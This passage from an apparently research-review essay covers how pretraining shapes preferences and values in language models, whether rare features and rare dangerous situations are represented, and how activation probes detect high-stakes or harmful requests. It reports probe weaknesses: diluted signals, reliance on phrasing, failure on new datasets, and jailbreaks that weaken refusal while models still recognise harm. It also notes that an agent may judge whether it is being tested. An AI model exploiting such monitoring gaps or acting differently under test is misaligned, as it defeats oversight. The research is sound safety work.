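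Their experiments are more encouraging than the theory. On RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better of two replies, the endogenous reward was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 63.8–70.1% for four reward models trained on human preferences. Its accuracy was 91% on safety and 85% on chat, but only 57% on maths and 53% on code. It did no better than guessing on the benchmark's hard pairs.

The model in this test was also Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. A model trained to write replies people like will give such replies a high probability, so the test can't show that the preferences came from pretraining.

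In a second experiment with the endogenous reward, Li and colleagues gave it instructions describing one of four fields, such as academia or entertainment, and tested it on preferences typical of each. It was most accurate, at 63–77%, when the instructions matched the preferences. With instructions for entertainment, its accuracy on academic preferences was only 30%, worse than guessing, because the instructions had reversed many of its choices. A single stored ranking of replies couldn't produce this reversal, so the model must contain something more like a collection of rankings for different audiences.

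There is also indirect evidence that preferences are easier to read from a model's representations than from its output probabilities. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compares two kinds of reward model trained on the same preferences, starting from the same language models. The first kind calculates its score from the model's representation of the whole reply, using a linear layer much like a probe. The second uses the log-probability of the reply relative to a reference model. The first kind was usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated replies, because the second relied more on the particular words. Training the second kind to reward one reply can even lower its reward for a paraphrase of that reply. On new subjects, such as maths and code, the second kind did as well or better. The evidence is indirect because these are trained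 reward models, not base models.

### Preference information and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues estimated how much information models' representations contain about which of two replies raters preferred. They used 10,000 samples from Tulu, a preference dataset, and the same coarse estimator as in their work on compression.

Across 47 models, this quantity correlated with average scores on six benchmarks (r = 0.76) more strongly than compression did. It also correlated with how well models follow precise instructions (r = 0.39).

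Better models may score higher on this measure without knowing more about what people want. Conklin's group point out that the preferred replies in Tulu are often just more relevant or more correct. A model that is good at maths can tell a correct solution from a wrong one, so it will tend to score well on both the maths benchmark and this measure, whatever it retains about people's wishes. A fairer test would use pairs of replies that are equally correct and differ only in matters of taste.

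The measure may also miss preferences that depend on the person, because it compares all the preferred replies, taken together, with all the rejected ones. If half the customers in the dataset want refunds and half want replacements, and each prefers the reply that offers what they want, then the preferred and rejected replies contain the same mix of refunds and replacements. The measure would find a difference only if the model also represents whether a reply suits the customer it is for.

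Comparing models before and after post-training shows roughly where the information comes from. In the Llama family, the post-trained models consistently had more preference information than the earlier checkpoints. Gemma 3 did too, but earlier Gemma models showed no significant pattern. Post-training hardly changed the overall complexity of the representations. Conklin's group therefore suggest that pretraining determines how a model compresses text in general, and that post-training then changes what the compressed version contains.

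### How much does later training have to add?

If a model has already learned most of what a task requires during pretraining, it should need little extra information to perform the task. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures that information as the length of the shortest program that gets the model to a given score. The length excludes the model's original weights but includes anything else the program needs, such as a prompt, training examples or adjustments to the weights.

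A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the base model OLMo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Without such a program, none of the three base models tested scored above 29.6%. A few hundred bytes can't contain much mathematics, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the weights.

Following instructions seems to take longer programs than maths. On a test with requirements such as exact word counts, the models needed programs of slightly more than 10 million bits to reach their best scores. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 4,358 bits for maths, which were enough for a good score but not the best one. For the same base model, OLMo3-7B, the best maths score took about 5 million bits and the best instruction-following score took about 25 million, or about five times as many.

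These are all upper bounds, because someone might find a shorter program. They also exclude the work of finding the program, so a short program doesn't mean developers need only a little human feedback. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference to scores. However, the post-training data included training material for both tests.

None of the tasks that Vergara-Browne and colleagues studied measures values or preferences, but the sun poems show how the idea could apply. ICM, which adds no information about the person, fails on this example. The sentence "I like poems that mention the sun" would probably be enough, and it contains only about 40 bits, at five or six bits a word. Pointing a model to a concept it already has can therefore take very few bits. Wentworth's argument for alignment by default depends on this, and also on the model having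 the right concept.

### Love and freedom

Preference training may be able to add the right information without removing the wrong information. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

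An earlier study looked at two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored forms of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored forms of "Freedom" highest. The new study found the same split across 54 versions of the questions. Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher, while Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever.

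The difference existed before any reward training. Christian's group found it in the probabilities that the base versions of Gemma and Llama assign to the same words. It also appeared in every pairing of the post-trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models they compared, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and it generally grew with model size.

They then trained their own reward models, using the same data and settings for both families. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In separate experiments, it took about 100,000 pairs to largely remove the difference between Gemma and Llama, and that many pairs didn't close the gap between either of them and Qwen, a third family.

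These reward models started from the post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama, so some of the difference could come from each company's post-training. But the same split appears in the base versions, which makes pretraining the more likely source. One-word answers are also an odd way to measure values. A model that prefers the word "Freedom" might still rank ordinary replies to customers much as the other model does. Christian and colleagues nevertheless expect the bias to carry over to chatbots trained with these reward models.

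The result doesn't fit well with the idea that prediction converges on human values. Gemma and Llama presumably both represent love and freedom, perhaps even in similar ways, but they rank the two differently. Learning the concepts people care about therefore doesn't determine how a model will weigh them, and a developer's choice of text and training methods can change the weighting.

### Whose preferences survive?

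People in any group rank things differently. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion-poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. The models' answers differed from the groups' about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Older and widowed people were among the groups the models reflected worst, and telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group didn't remove the mismatch. Those models are now several generations old, and researchers disagree about how stable a model's answers to such questions are.

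The newer work on base models mostly can't detect the loss of minority views, because of how researchers build the tests. For many of its items, ETHICS required at least four of five annotators, all from the US, Canada or the UK, to agree, and it left out ambiguous items. The correct answers in the Alpaca test are majority votes. A model could get a perfect score on either test without retaining anything about what dissenters think.

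Alizadeh's group also tested whether models affirm the same human rights for 213 groups of people, which doesn't measure whether the models know what those groups prefer. Base models gave a wrong answer 12% of the time and ICM's labels were wrong 4% of the time, with the smallest improvements for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be correct. For example, one version of the test states that people from a given country have the right to leave it, and a well-informed model might reasonably answer "False" for North Korea. When the statements said "should have" instead of "have", all the models made far fewer errors.

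In theory, pretraining can preserve minority preferences. If 30% of customers in a given situation prefer a refund and say so, the next-token loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a 30% probability. The experiment with instructions for different fields also suggests that a model can hold several conflicting rankings at once. The larger risk for a minority of that size may come later, when developers turn preferences into a single score and train a chatbot to maximise it.

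Suppose 70% of customers prefer a reply that offers a replacement and 30% prefer one that offers a refund. A standard reward model, trained on enough of their choices, gives the replacement a score that is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The size of the gap preserves the 70/30 split, though not which customers are on which side. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of replies with high scores, with a penalty β for moving away from the original model:

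new probability ∝ original probability × e^(score/β)

If the original model offered each remedy half the time and β is 1, the chatbot ends up offering a replacement 70% of the time. If β is 0.1, it offers one more than 99.9% of the time, and the 30% of people who prefer the other remedy are almost never offered it.

The endogenous reward has the same effect. Because the reward is a log-probability, training on it raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add to 1. A reply that the original model gave 70% of the time rises to 84% with β = 1 and to more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. Li's group set β to 0.01 when they trained a model on maths problems this way, and the model's scores improved. Concentrating on the most likely answer can help when only one answer is right, but these customers want different things.

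## What happens to features that are rare in the training text?

A warning sign may come up in only one letter in a million, far less often than a preference that 30% of customers share. Suppose a customer complains that her washing machine is noisy and mentions in passing that it gives her a tingle when she touches it. The metal casing may be live, so a good reply begins with a warning to cut the power, and a reply only about the noise could get her killed.

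Whether a model keeps a feature this rare depends largely on how much it must store to recognise the feature. Models learn almost nothing about arbitrary facts below a certain frequency. But a rare situation made of familiar parts may need very little extra storage.

### What an average can hide

A model's excess loss is the number of bits per token it loses compared with an ideal predictor. Suppose the excess averages ε over all text, and a class of situations accounts for a share q of the tokens. No model can beat the ideal predictor on average in the remaining text, so good results there can't offset bad ones in this class. That gives a limit:

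excess loss within the class ≤ ε/q

If ε is 0.01 bits and q is one in a million, the limit is 10,000 bits per token. A model that guessed at random among 100,000 tokens would have a loss of only about 17 bits per token, so the limit doesn't rule out even random guessing. With the same ε, the limit falls below 17 bits only for classes that make up more than about one token in 1,700.

Developers wouldn't see the problem in the average loss either. If a model's loss were 5 bits per token higher than it could be on every letter of this kind, its average loss would rise by five millionths of a bit per token.

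This is a worst case, and a model with a low average loss could still perform very well in rare situations. To judge how likely the worst case is, we need to know roughly what a model gives up by representing a rare feature.

### What a rare feature has to pay for

One way to estimate whether training keeps a rare feature is to treat training as a search for the shortest description of the corpus. The description consists of the weights and the text encoded using them. A feature then belongs in the weights only if it saves more bits in the encoded text than it adds to the weights.

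If recognising a live casing saves 3 bits in each of 200 documents, it saves 600 bits in all. The number of parameters this saving justifies depends on how many bits each parameter can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact came up 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it came up 100 times. Morris and colleagues measured 3.6 bits per parameter with random strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits for another family of transformers trained on random labels. That is below the range of 2 to 4 bits that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes from earlier work.

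| What the models stored | Bits per parameter | Parameters that 600 bits pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 300 |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 600 |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 167 |
| Random labels | 0.8 | 750 |

None of these is enough to justify giving a feature its own direction. In a model with 4,096-dimensional representations, a new direction takes 4,096 numbers, and the model needs weights both to detect the feature and to act on it. At 2 bits per parameter, one direction would save as many bits as it takes to store only after about 2,700 documents containing the feature.

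The calculation is a heuristic, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step, doesn't actually minimise description length. It has no built-in penalty for using more parameters, so a model with spare capacity could learn a feature that the calculation predicts it won't. The exact update rule also matters. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) compares several rules on a question-answering task with common and rare items. Muon and Adam did about equally well on the common items, but Muon did much better on the rare ones, and plain stochastic gradient descent did poorly on them.

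In a model that is already full, however, the calculation overstates the value of storing the rare feature. The same 300 parameters could hold 600 bits of facts that each come up 1,000 times, which would save 600,000 bits in total instead of 600.

### A threshold for rare facts

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, turned this competition for space into a theory and tested it. They compare a model to someone packing a knapsack, who fills it with whatever is worth most per unit of space. Suppose a model has M bits of capacity, and its loss on ordinary web text falls with M as A/M^α. One more bit of capacity then lowers that loss by αA/M^(α+1). If the model uses the bit for a fact that comes up with frequency f, it lowers the average loss by about f. So the fact is worth storing only if

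f > αA/M^(α+1)

Below this threshold, an ideal learner stores nothing about the fact, even if it has enough capacity to hold every fact of that kind.

Gu's group mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text and trained a model with 70 million parameters on it. When biographies made up 25% of the text or less, the model could recall almost none of the details, and its recall began to improve steadily only above 30%. Longer training barely helped. At 20%, where each person accounted for less than a millionth of the text, recall was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

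The researchers could improve recall by removing some of the biographies. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing from a set of 1.28 million biographies. When they kept 56% of the set, so that each remaining biography appeared more often, accuracy rose to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero.

The number of times a model sees something is a poor guide to whether the model will learn it. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of "junk" text for every useful one, their models' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures per fact, but only by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A model may therefore learn rare material much better if something in the text marks it as the kind of material worth storing.

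Larger models have lower thresholds. In a further experiment, Gu and colleagues found that the threshold fell with model size M roughly as 1/M^1.15, close to the 1/M^1.28 that their theory predicted from the loss curve. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar trend in Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often the facts appeared in training.

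In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) reach nearly the same formula from a different starting point. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, called quanta, and that networks learn the most frequently used ones first. If each unit takes C parameters, a model with N parameters learns the N/C most common units. If the k-th most common unit also has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), the rarest unit the model learns has a frequency proportional to 1/N^(α+1). For the Pythia models they measured an α of about 0.083, so a model with ten times as many parameters would learn units about 12 times rarer.

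"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested the idea on networks of different sizes, using 500 small tasks that varied widely in frequency. Larger networks solved more of the tasks, roughly in order of frequency, and each task went from unsolved to solved quite suddenly. The pattern is less clear in real language models. The loss on some tokens drops suddenly at a particular model size, but on most tokens it improves at several sizes, which suggests that predicting them draws on several units at once.

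### More features than dimensions

A feature also needs space in the model's activations. If every feature needed its own dimension, a 4,096-wide model could represent only 4,096 features at a time and would be unlikely to represent rare ones.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can get around this limit. They trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

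This arrangement is called superposition. Suppose one feature in the pentagon is active with strength 1. Measuring along the other features' directions would give false readings of 0.31 for its two nearest neighbours, which are 72° away, and −0.81 for the two further away. But a network can subtract 0.31 from every reading and set negative results to zero, which leaves only the correct feature. This method fails when several features are active together, so it suits features that are usually off. Higher dimensions have much more room, and two random directions in a 4,096-wide model typically overlap by only about 1/64.

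Rare features seldom interfere with others. But the network has to filter out false readings of a rare feature on every input where it is absent, and it benefits from a correct reading only on the few inputs where it is present.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out how a network should divide up the space. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

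Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction for feature i, and the sum covers all features, including i. Each feature in the pentagon has a capacity of 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 0.4, and the five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions available.

The loss is lowest when moving a little capacity from one feature to another would not reduce it further. Reverse water-filling follows the same logic, except that here no feature can use more than one dimension. The most important features each get a full dimension, moderately important ones share dimensions, and the least important get no capacity.

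The middle group is larger when features are sparser. In the toy model that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly, a feature gets a full dimension if its importance v exceeds a level λ, and nothing if v is below 2λ/(k − 1). Here k is the kurtosis, which is higher when features are usually off and occasionally strong. With k = 21, a feature gets some space once its importance exceeds a tenth of λ. With k = 201, the threshold is a hundredth of λ. When k is 3 or below, no features share dimensions.

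In their model, each feature's importance is a fixed number. In a language model, it would depend on how often the feature occurs and how much it improves prediction when it does. The live casing would occur very rarely and improve prediction moderately when it did.

### Dropped or blurred?

What happens to rare features depends on how strongly a network uses superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) controlled the degree of superposition in a toy model by changing weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights during training.

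With weak superposition, the network represented only the most frequent features, about as many as it had dimensions. Its loss closely matched the total frequency of the features it did not represent.

With strong superposition, every feature got a direction, and the loss came from overlaps between directions. The typical squared overlap in a network of width m was about 1/m, so doubling the width halved the loss. Frequent features were still represented better than rare ones, because only about m²/2 features could have nearly separate directions. The network packed the rarer ones into a smaller region, where some overlapped almost completely and extra width hardly helped. A model like this wouldn't drop the live casing, but might confuse it with other rare things.

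Liu and colleagues conclude that real language models are in the strong regime. They examined models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured its row in the output matrix, which turns the final representation into a score for every token. Although the tokens far outnumbered the dimensions, every row had a length well above zero. The overlaps shrank roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91.

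This is good evidence about tokens, but it doesn't transfer easily to situations. A model has to give every token a score at every position, so even a token that almost never occurs needs a direction that keeps its score low. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the strong superposition they found. Nothing similar forces a model to have a direction for live casings. Vocabularies also contain only tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, so in most models they all fit within the m²/2 limit, which is about 8 million for a width of 4,096. The number of distinct situations people write about could be far larger.

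*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, September 2026) showed that the same toy network can represent more features as it gets wider, until it represents them all. The experiments used 10,000 features, of which 50 were active at a time on average. In narrow networks, some features got a direction and others got almost none, even though all were equally frequent.

The explanation is a trade-off. Leaving out a feature costs the same at any width, whereas including it causes interference that shrinks as the network gets wider. The two balance at a critical width of roughly

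m* ~ E log(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. For the 10,000 features this is around 265, up to a constant factor. For 10 million features, with 50 still active at once, it would be only about 610. Width may therefore be a smaller obstacle for rare features than one would expect, provided that only a few features are active at a time.

When some features were rarer than others, the rare ones were the last to get a direction, and the critical width rose. Guo and colleagues studied only moderately uneven frequencies, but word frequencies are very uneven. They note that earlier research on distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, found that small models narrower than a similar critical width permanently lost some of the large model's features.

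Some evidence suggests that large language models also divide up their space by importance. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to the same text in independently trained models with up to 30 billion parameters. Doubling the number of neurons increased the number of these shared neurons by only about 40–60%. The shared neurons became more selective with scale, while most others still responded to a mixture of things. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a version of the capacity argument, in which important features get their own neurons and the rest share. This explanation fits the data, but they didn't measure the importance of individual features directly.

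The toy networks of Elhage, Liu and Guo are a limited guide to language models because they receive the features as inputs and only have to pass them on. A language model has to work out from the words that a casing may be live. It could have plenty of room in its activations for that feature and still have no weights that detect it.

### Which facts become easy to read?

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured how frequency affects the form in which a model represents facts. They studied 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother. For each relation, they used eight examples to fit a single linear map from the model's representation of the subject (France) to its representation of the answer (Paris). They scored each map by how often using it to edit a subject's representation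 made the model give a different answer of their choice.

The score correlated strongly with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the training text (r = 0.82). The frequency of the subject or the answer alone was a weaker guide (r = 0.66 and 0.59). The scores were consistently above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together often enough on average:

| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences needed |
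|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

It didn't matter how far training had progressed when a relation reached the threshold. The smallest model needed the most exposure, which is consistent with the capacity argument, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

A model can store a fact even when it falls short of the threshold. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples. The linear map scored only 44%. The model had stored these facts, but in a form that the linear map captured poorly. A linear probe may miss a rare feature for the same reason.

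Other tools for reading activations can also miss rare concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), researchers trained a second network to break down the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet into a dictionary of features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working features, and it was more likely than not to include a named thing, such as a chemical element, if the name appeared at least once in roughly 12 million tokens. Finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would probably take about a billion features. The result is also mildly encouraging, because it shows that a large model can have separate features for things that people seldom mention by name.

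Situations probably behave differently from facts. Nothing else in the training text implies that the star Arcturus is in the constellation Boötes, so a model has to memorise it. But anyone who knows how electricity works can infer that a washing machine is dangerous if it gives a tingle when touched. Merullo and colleagues left relations that aren't factual to future research. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) finds that models acquired some broader concepts far earlier than the frequency of their names would suggest. These were mostly compact procedures, such as splitting a long proof into smaller results. Models acquired some concepts with very common names, such as "active voice", much later. However, the frequency of a name is a crude measure of how often a model encounters the concept, since people can use a procedure without naming it.

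### New combinations of common features

The customer's letter is rare because it combines household appliances, tingling hands and electric shocks, which people often write about separately. Suppose each of these three features appears in one document in 1,000, independently of the others. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, in documents of 1,000 tokens each, would have 15 million documents containing each feature, but only about 15 containing all three. A model could therefore learn each feature thoroughly from a corpus that almost never combines them.

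Combining existing features takes much less capacity than storing a new one. If a model already has a million features, specifying three of them takes about 60 bits. At a saving of 3 bits per document, 20 documents would offset those bits, compared with 2,700 for an entirely new direction. If the features' effects simply add up, so that each makes advice about cutting the power more likely, the model doesn't need to store the combination at all.

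The description is sixty bits long, but gradient descent has to find actual weights. A neuron that detects the combination has 4,096 input weights, though superposition allows the same neuron to serve other purposes too.

Some evidence supports this reply. Michaud and colleagues infer that most predictions draw on several skills at once. If so, models combine common skills all the time. Models that process images and text also do well with rare pairs of colours and objects. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example of yellow bananas, which people seldom describe as yellow because the colour is obvious. A model can still handle the pair because yellow things and bananas are each common in its training data. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests CLIP on new combinations of familiar objects and finds that the objects'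 frequency in pretraining predicts how well it does. So models can handle a new combination only if its parts are common.

Some concepts combine less neatly than colours do. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* points out that black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam", so a model learns less about "before" from each example. Intentions may be more like "before" than like "black". An intention to deceive looks very different in a letter from a supposed cousin and in a fake invoice, so if one is common in the training text and the other is rare, the common one may not help the model much with the rare one.

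Models can also need training in combining skills. Gu and colleagues found the same kind of threshold when they trained models to calculate the slope between two points, which takes only two subtractions and a division. However, their models were small and may never have learned to divide.

The reply that a model can combine what it has learned about the separate parts is weakest when the danger comes from how those parts interact. Bleach and ammonia are both ordinary cleaning products, but mixing them produces a poisonous gas. Adding up what a model has learned about each wouldn't produce the warning. The model has to learn about the pair, which is easy in this case because people write about it so often. When people rarely mention a dangerous pair, the threshold applies again, this time to the frequency of the pair.

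Superposition may also cause trouble, especially with new combinations of features. Guo and colleagues calculated that the loss from placing two features in opposite directions is proportional to how often both are active. If two features almost never occur together in training, a network can make them share a dimension with almost no increase in loss. Large models have enough dimensions that they should rarely need to do this, but where they do, the two features would partly cancel out in the first letter that contained both.

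## Are rare safety-relevant situations recognised?

Language models recognise many dangerous requests, but most of the evidence comes from blatant examples of kinds that people often write about. How far this evidence applies to rare situations depends on what makes them rare.

Some rare safety-relevant situations are unusual combinations of familiar parts. For example, a man asks for help with a script that will email his passwords to his sister on Monday, and adds that he won't be around to do it himself. He may be going on holiday, or he may be planning to kill himself. People often write about scripts and about suicide, but seldom about both in one message.

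Other situations involve a concept that few people write about. For example, a school technician might ask how to loosen the cap on an old bottle of ether with crystals around its neck. The crystals may be peroxides, which can explode when the cap turns. Knowing about stuck caps doesn't help a model recognise this danger, so it needs to have learned the relevant chemistry or to find it in the prompt.

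A few situations have no precedent in human writing. Companies now use models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. An agent may have to work out whether the files it is reading belong to a real business or to a test of its behaviour, and no human author has been in that position.

### Adding toxic text

If frequency determines how well a model represents a concept, changing how often the concept appears in the corpus should change the representation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this with toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful language. They trained versions of OLMo-1B on the same amount of text from C4, which contains very little toxic text, and varied the share of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, from 0 to 25% of the corpus.

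They expected more toxic text to help because of a toy experiment on superposition. They trained a transformer with four-dimensional representations on data with 12 features, so the features' directions had to overlap. They measured a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other feature's, which is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. With 12 features in four dimensions, the average entanglement can't be lower than 0.43, and it was about 0.8 in the experiment. Features with less training data were more entangled than the rest, and the gap closed as their data increased.

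In the OLMo models, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each attention head (a component that moves information between positions) to detect toxic sentences. Average accuracy was slightly higher when the training data included 25% 4chan text than when it included none. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.67 to 1.18. The paper gives no unit, but only percentage points make sense. If the calculation treated the heads of one model as independent measurements, the interval is too narrow. More heads also reached high accuracy, which is more useful than the average gain because steering works best on those heads.

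Steering away from toxicity did become much more effective:

| 4chan text in corpus | Steering | Toxicity of output (0–100) | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained only on C4. When steering raised both models' loss on ordinary text to about the same level, the 4chan model's output was less than half as toxic as the C4 model's. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again, but it stayed below that of the C4 model.

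These models are small and were trained on at most 26 billion tokens, and 4chan differs from C4 in many ways besides toxicity. The lowest nonzero share of 4chan data was 5%. The experiment supports a link between how common a concept is and how easily a probe can separate it, but it is a poor guide to concepts that appear once in a million documents.

### Removing a topic

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to remove an entire topic from the pretraining data. They wanted models that couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon, even someone with full access to the weights. Their strongest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, about 8% of pretraining documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining text.

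Multiple-choice questions were a poor test of what the filtered models had not learned, because always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the standard set right. O'Brien and colleagues also measured the probability the model gave each answer when it was not shown the alternatives. The filtered models did about as well as chance on this version, and they showed no noticeable loss of unrelated knowledge. Even further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the topic did not easily restore the missing knowledge.

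However, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Filtering had removed stored facts but not the ability to read about the topic and draw conclusions. Similarly, a model that had never read about peroxides in old ether could probably use a safety sheet that mentioned them. But the technician's question doesn't include one, and a model that doesn't recognise the crystals as unusual has no reason to look for it.

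These tests measured factual knowledge, not whether a model recognises dangerous requests. A filtered model might still respond cautiously to a question about a virus because the question resembles other worrying ones.

### Probes for high stakes and harm

The best evidence that models detect dangerous situations in general comes from McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They define a conversation as high-stakes if it suggests that the model's actions or output could have serious real-world consequences. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's representations of conversations written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six quite different collections, including medical notes and messages about mental health.

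The probes' average AUC was above 0.91. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models that McKenzie and colleagues prompted or fine-tuned for the task, and used roughly a millionth of the computation.

An AUC of 0.91 is less impressive when the target is rare. The best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations when its threshold was set to flag 1% of low-stakes ones by mistake. The test sets contained equal numbers of each. If only one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, then out of a million conversations the probe would catch 430 of the 1,000 high-stakes ones and raise 9,990 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter that takes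 little compute, with a more compute-intensive model checking the cases they flag.

The test sets also contained few borderline cases. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each conversation, and the researchers dropped those with middling or low-confidence ratings. A message like the one about the passwords might well have been dropped.

Their hand-written test prompts come closer to it. When a prompt asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions for harassing people in the street, the harmless first part lowered the probe's score. The best probes combine evidence from the whole conversation, which can dilute a short hint. Suppose a probe averages the scores of 500 tokens, where positive scores mean high stakes. If 15 tokens of the man's message score 5 and the other 485 score −1, the average is −0.82, and the probe classifies the message as low-stakes. A probe that used only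 the highest-scoring token would catch it but be more easily misled by single words. Even the probe that combined all the tokens misjudged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, because of the word "emergency".

A probe for danger might also just be detecting that the model is about to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found different directions for harmfulness and refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing whether it judges the request harmful.

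Certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, which also barely changes when models are fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. This supports Andreoletti's observation that models can recognise a request as harmful while complying with it.

A third set of results is harder to interpret. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.1-8B detected harmful content with F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. (F1 combines the share of harmful cases a detector catches with the share of cases it flags that are actually harmful.) The paper concludes that the information is linearly separable. But the probes had 12.6 million parameters, compared with about 4,100 for a linear probe on the same model's final layer, so they may have done much of the computation needed to separate harmful from harmless content themselves.

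### Failures on new data

Probes for harmful requests often fail when the requests come from a different collection. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate one collection of harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same sources, but did much worse on two other collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench:

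| Model | Harmful requests used in training | Same sources | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTails | 99.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTails | 99.6% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent, so that a question about how to make a bomb became one about how to make bread. The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of these rewritten requests as harmless, depending on the model and collection. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to 83–100%. The probes had therefore relied heavily on the phrasing of harmful requests. They also relied on individual words, and misclassified 40–80% of harmless questions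 such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program).

The accuracy figures may overstate the probe's failure. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so an accuracy of 0.4% means that the probe classified nearly all of them as harmless. That can happen if the new dataset shifts all of the probe's scores downwards, even if harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones.

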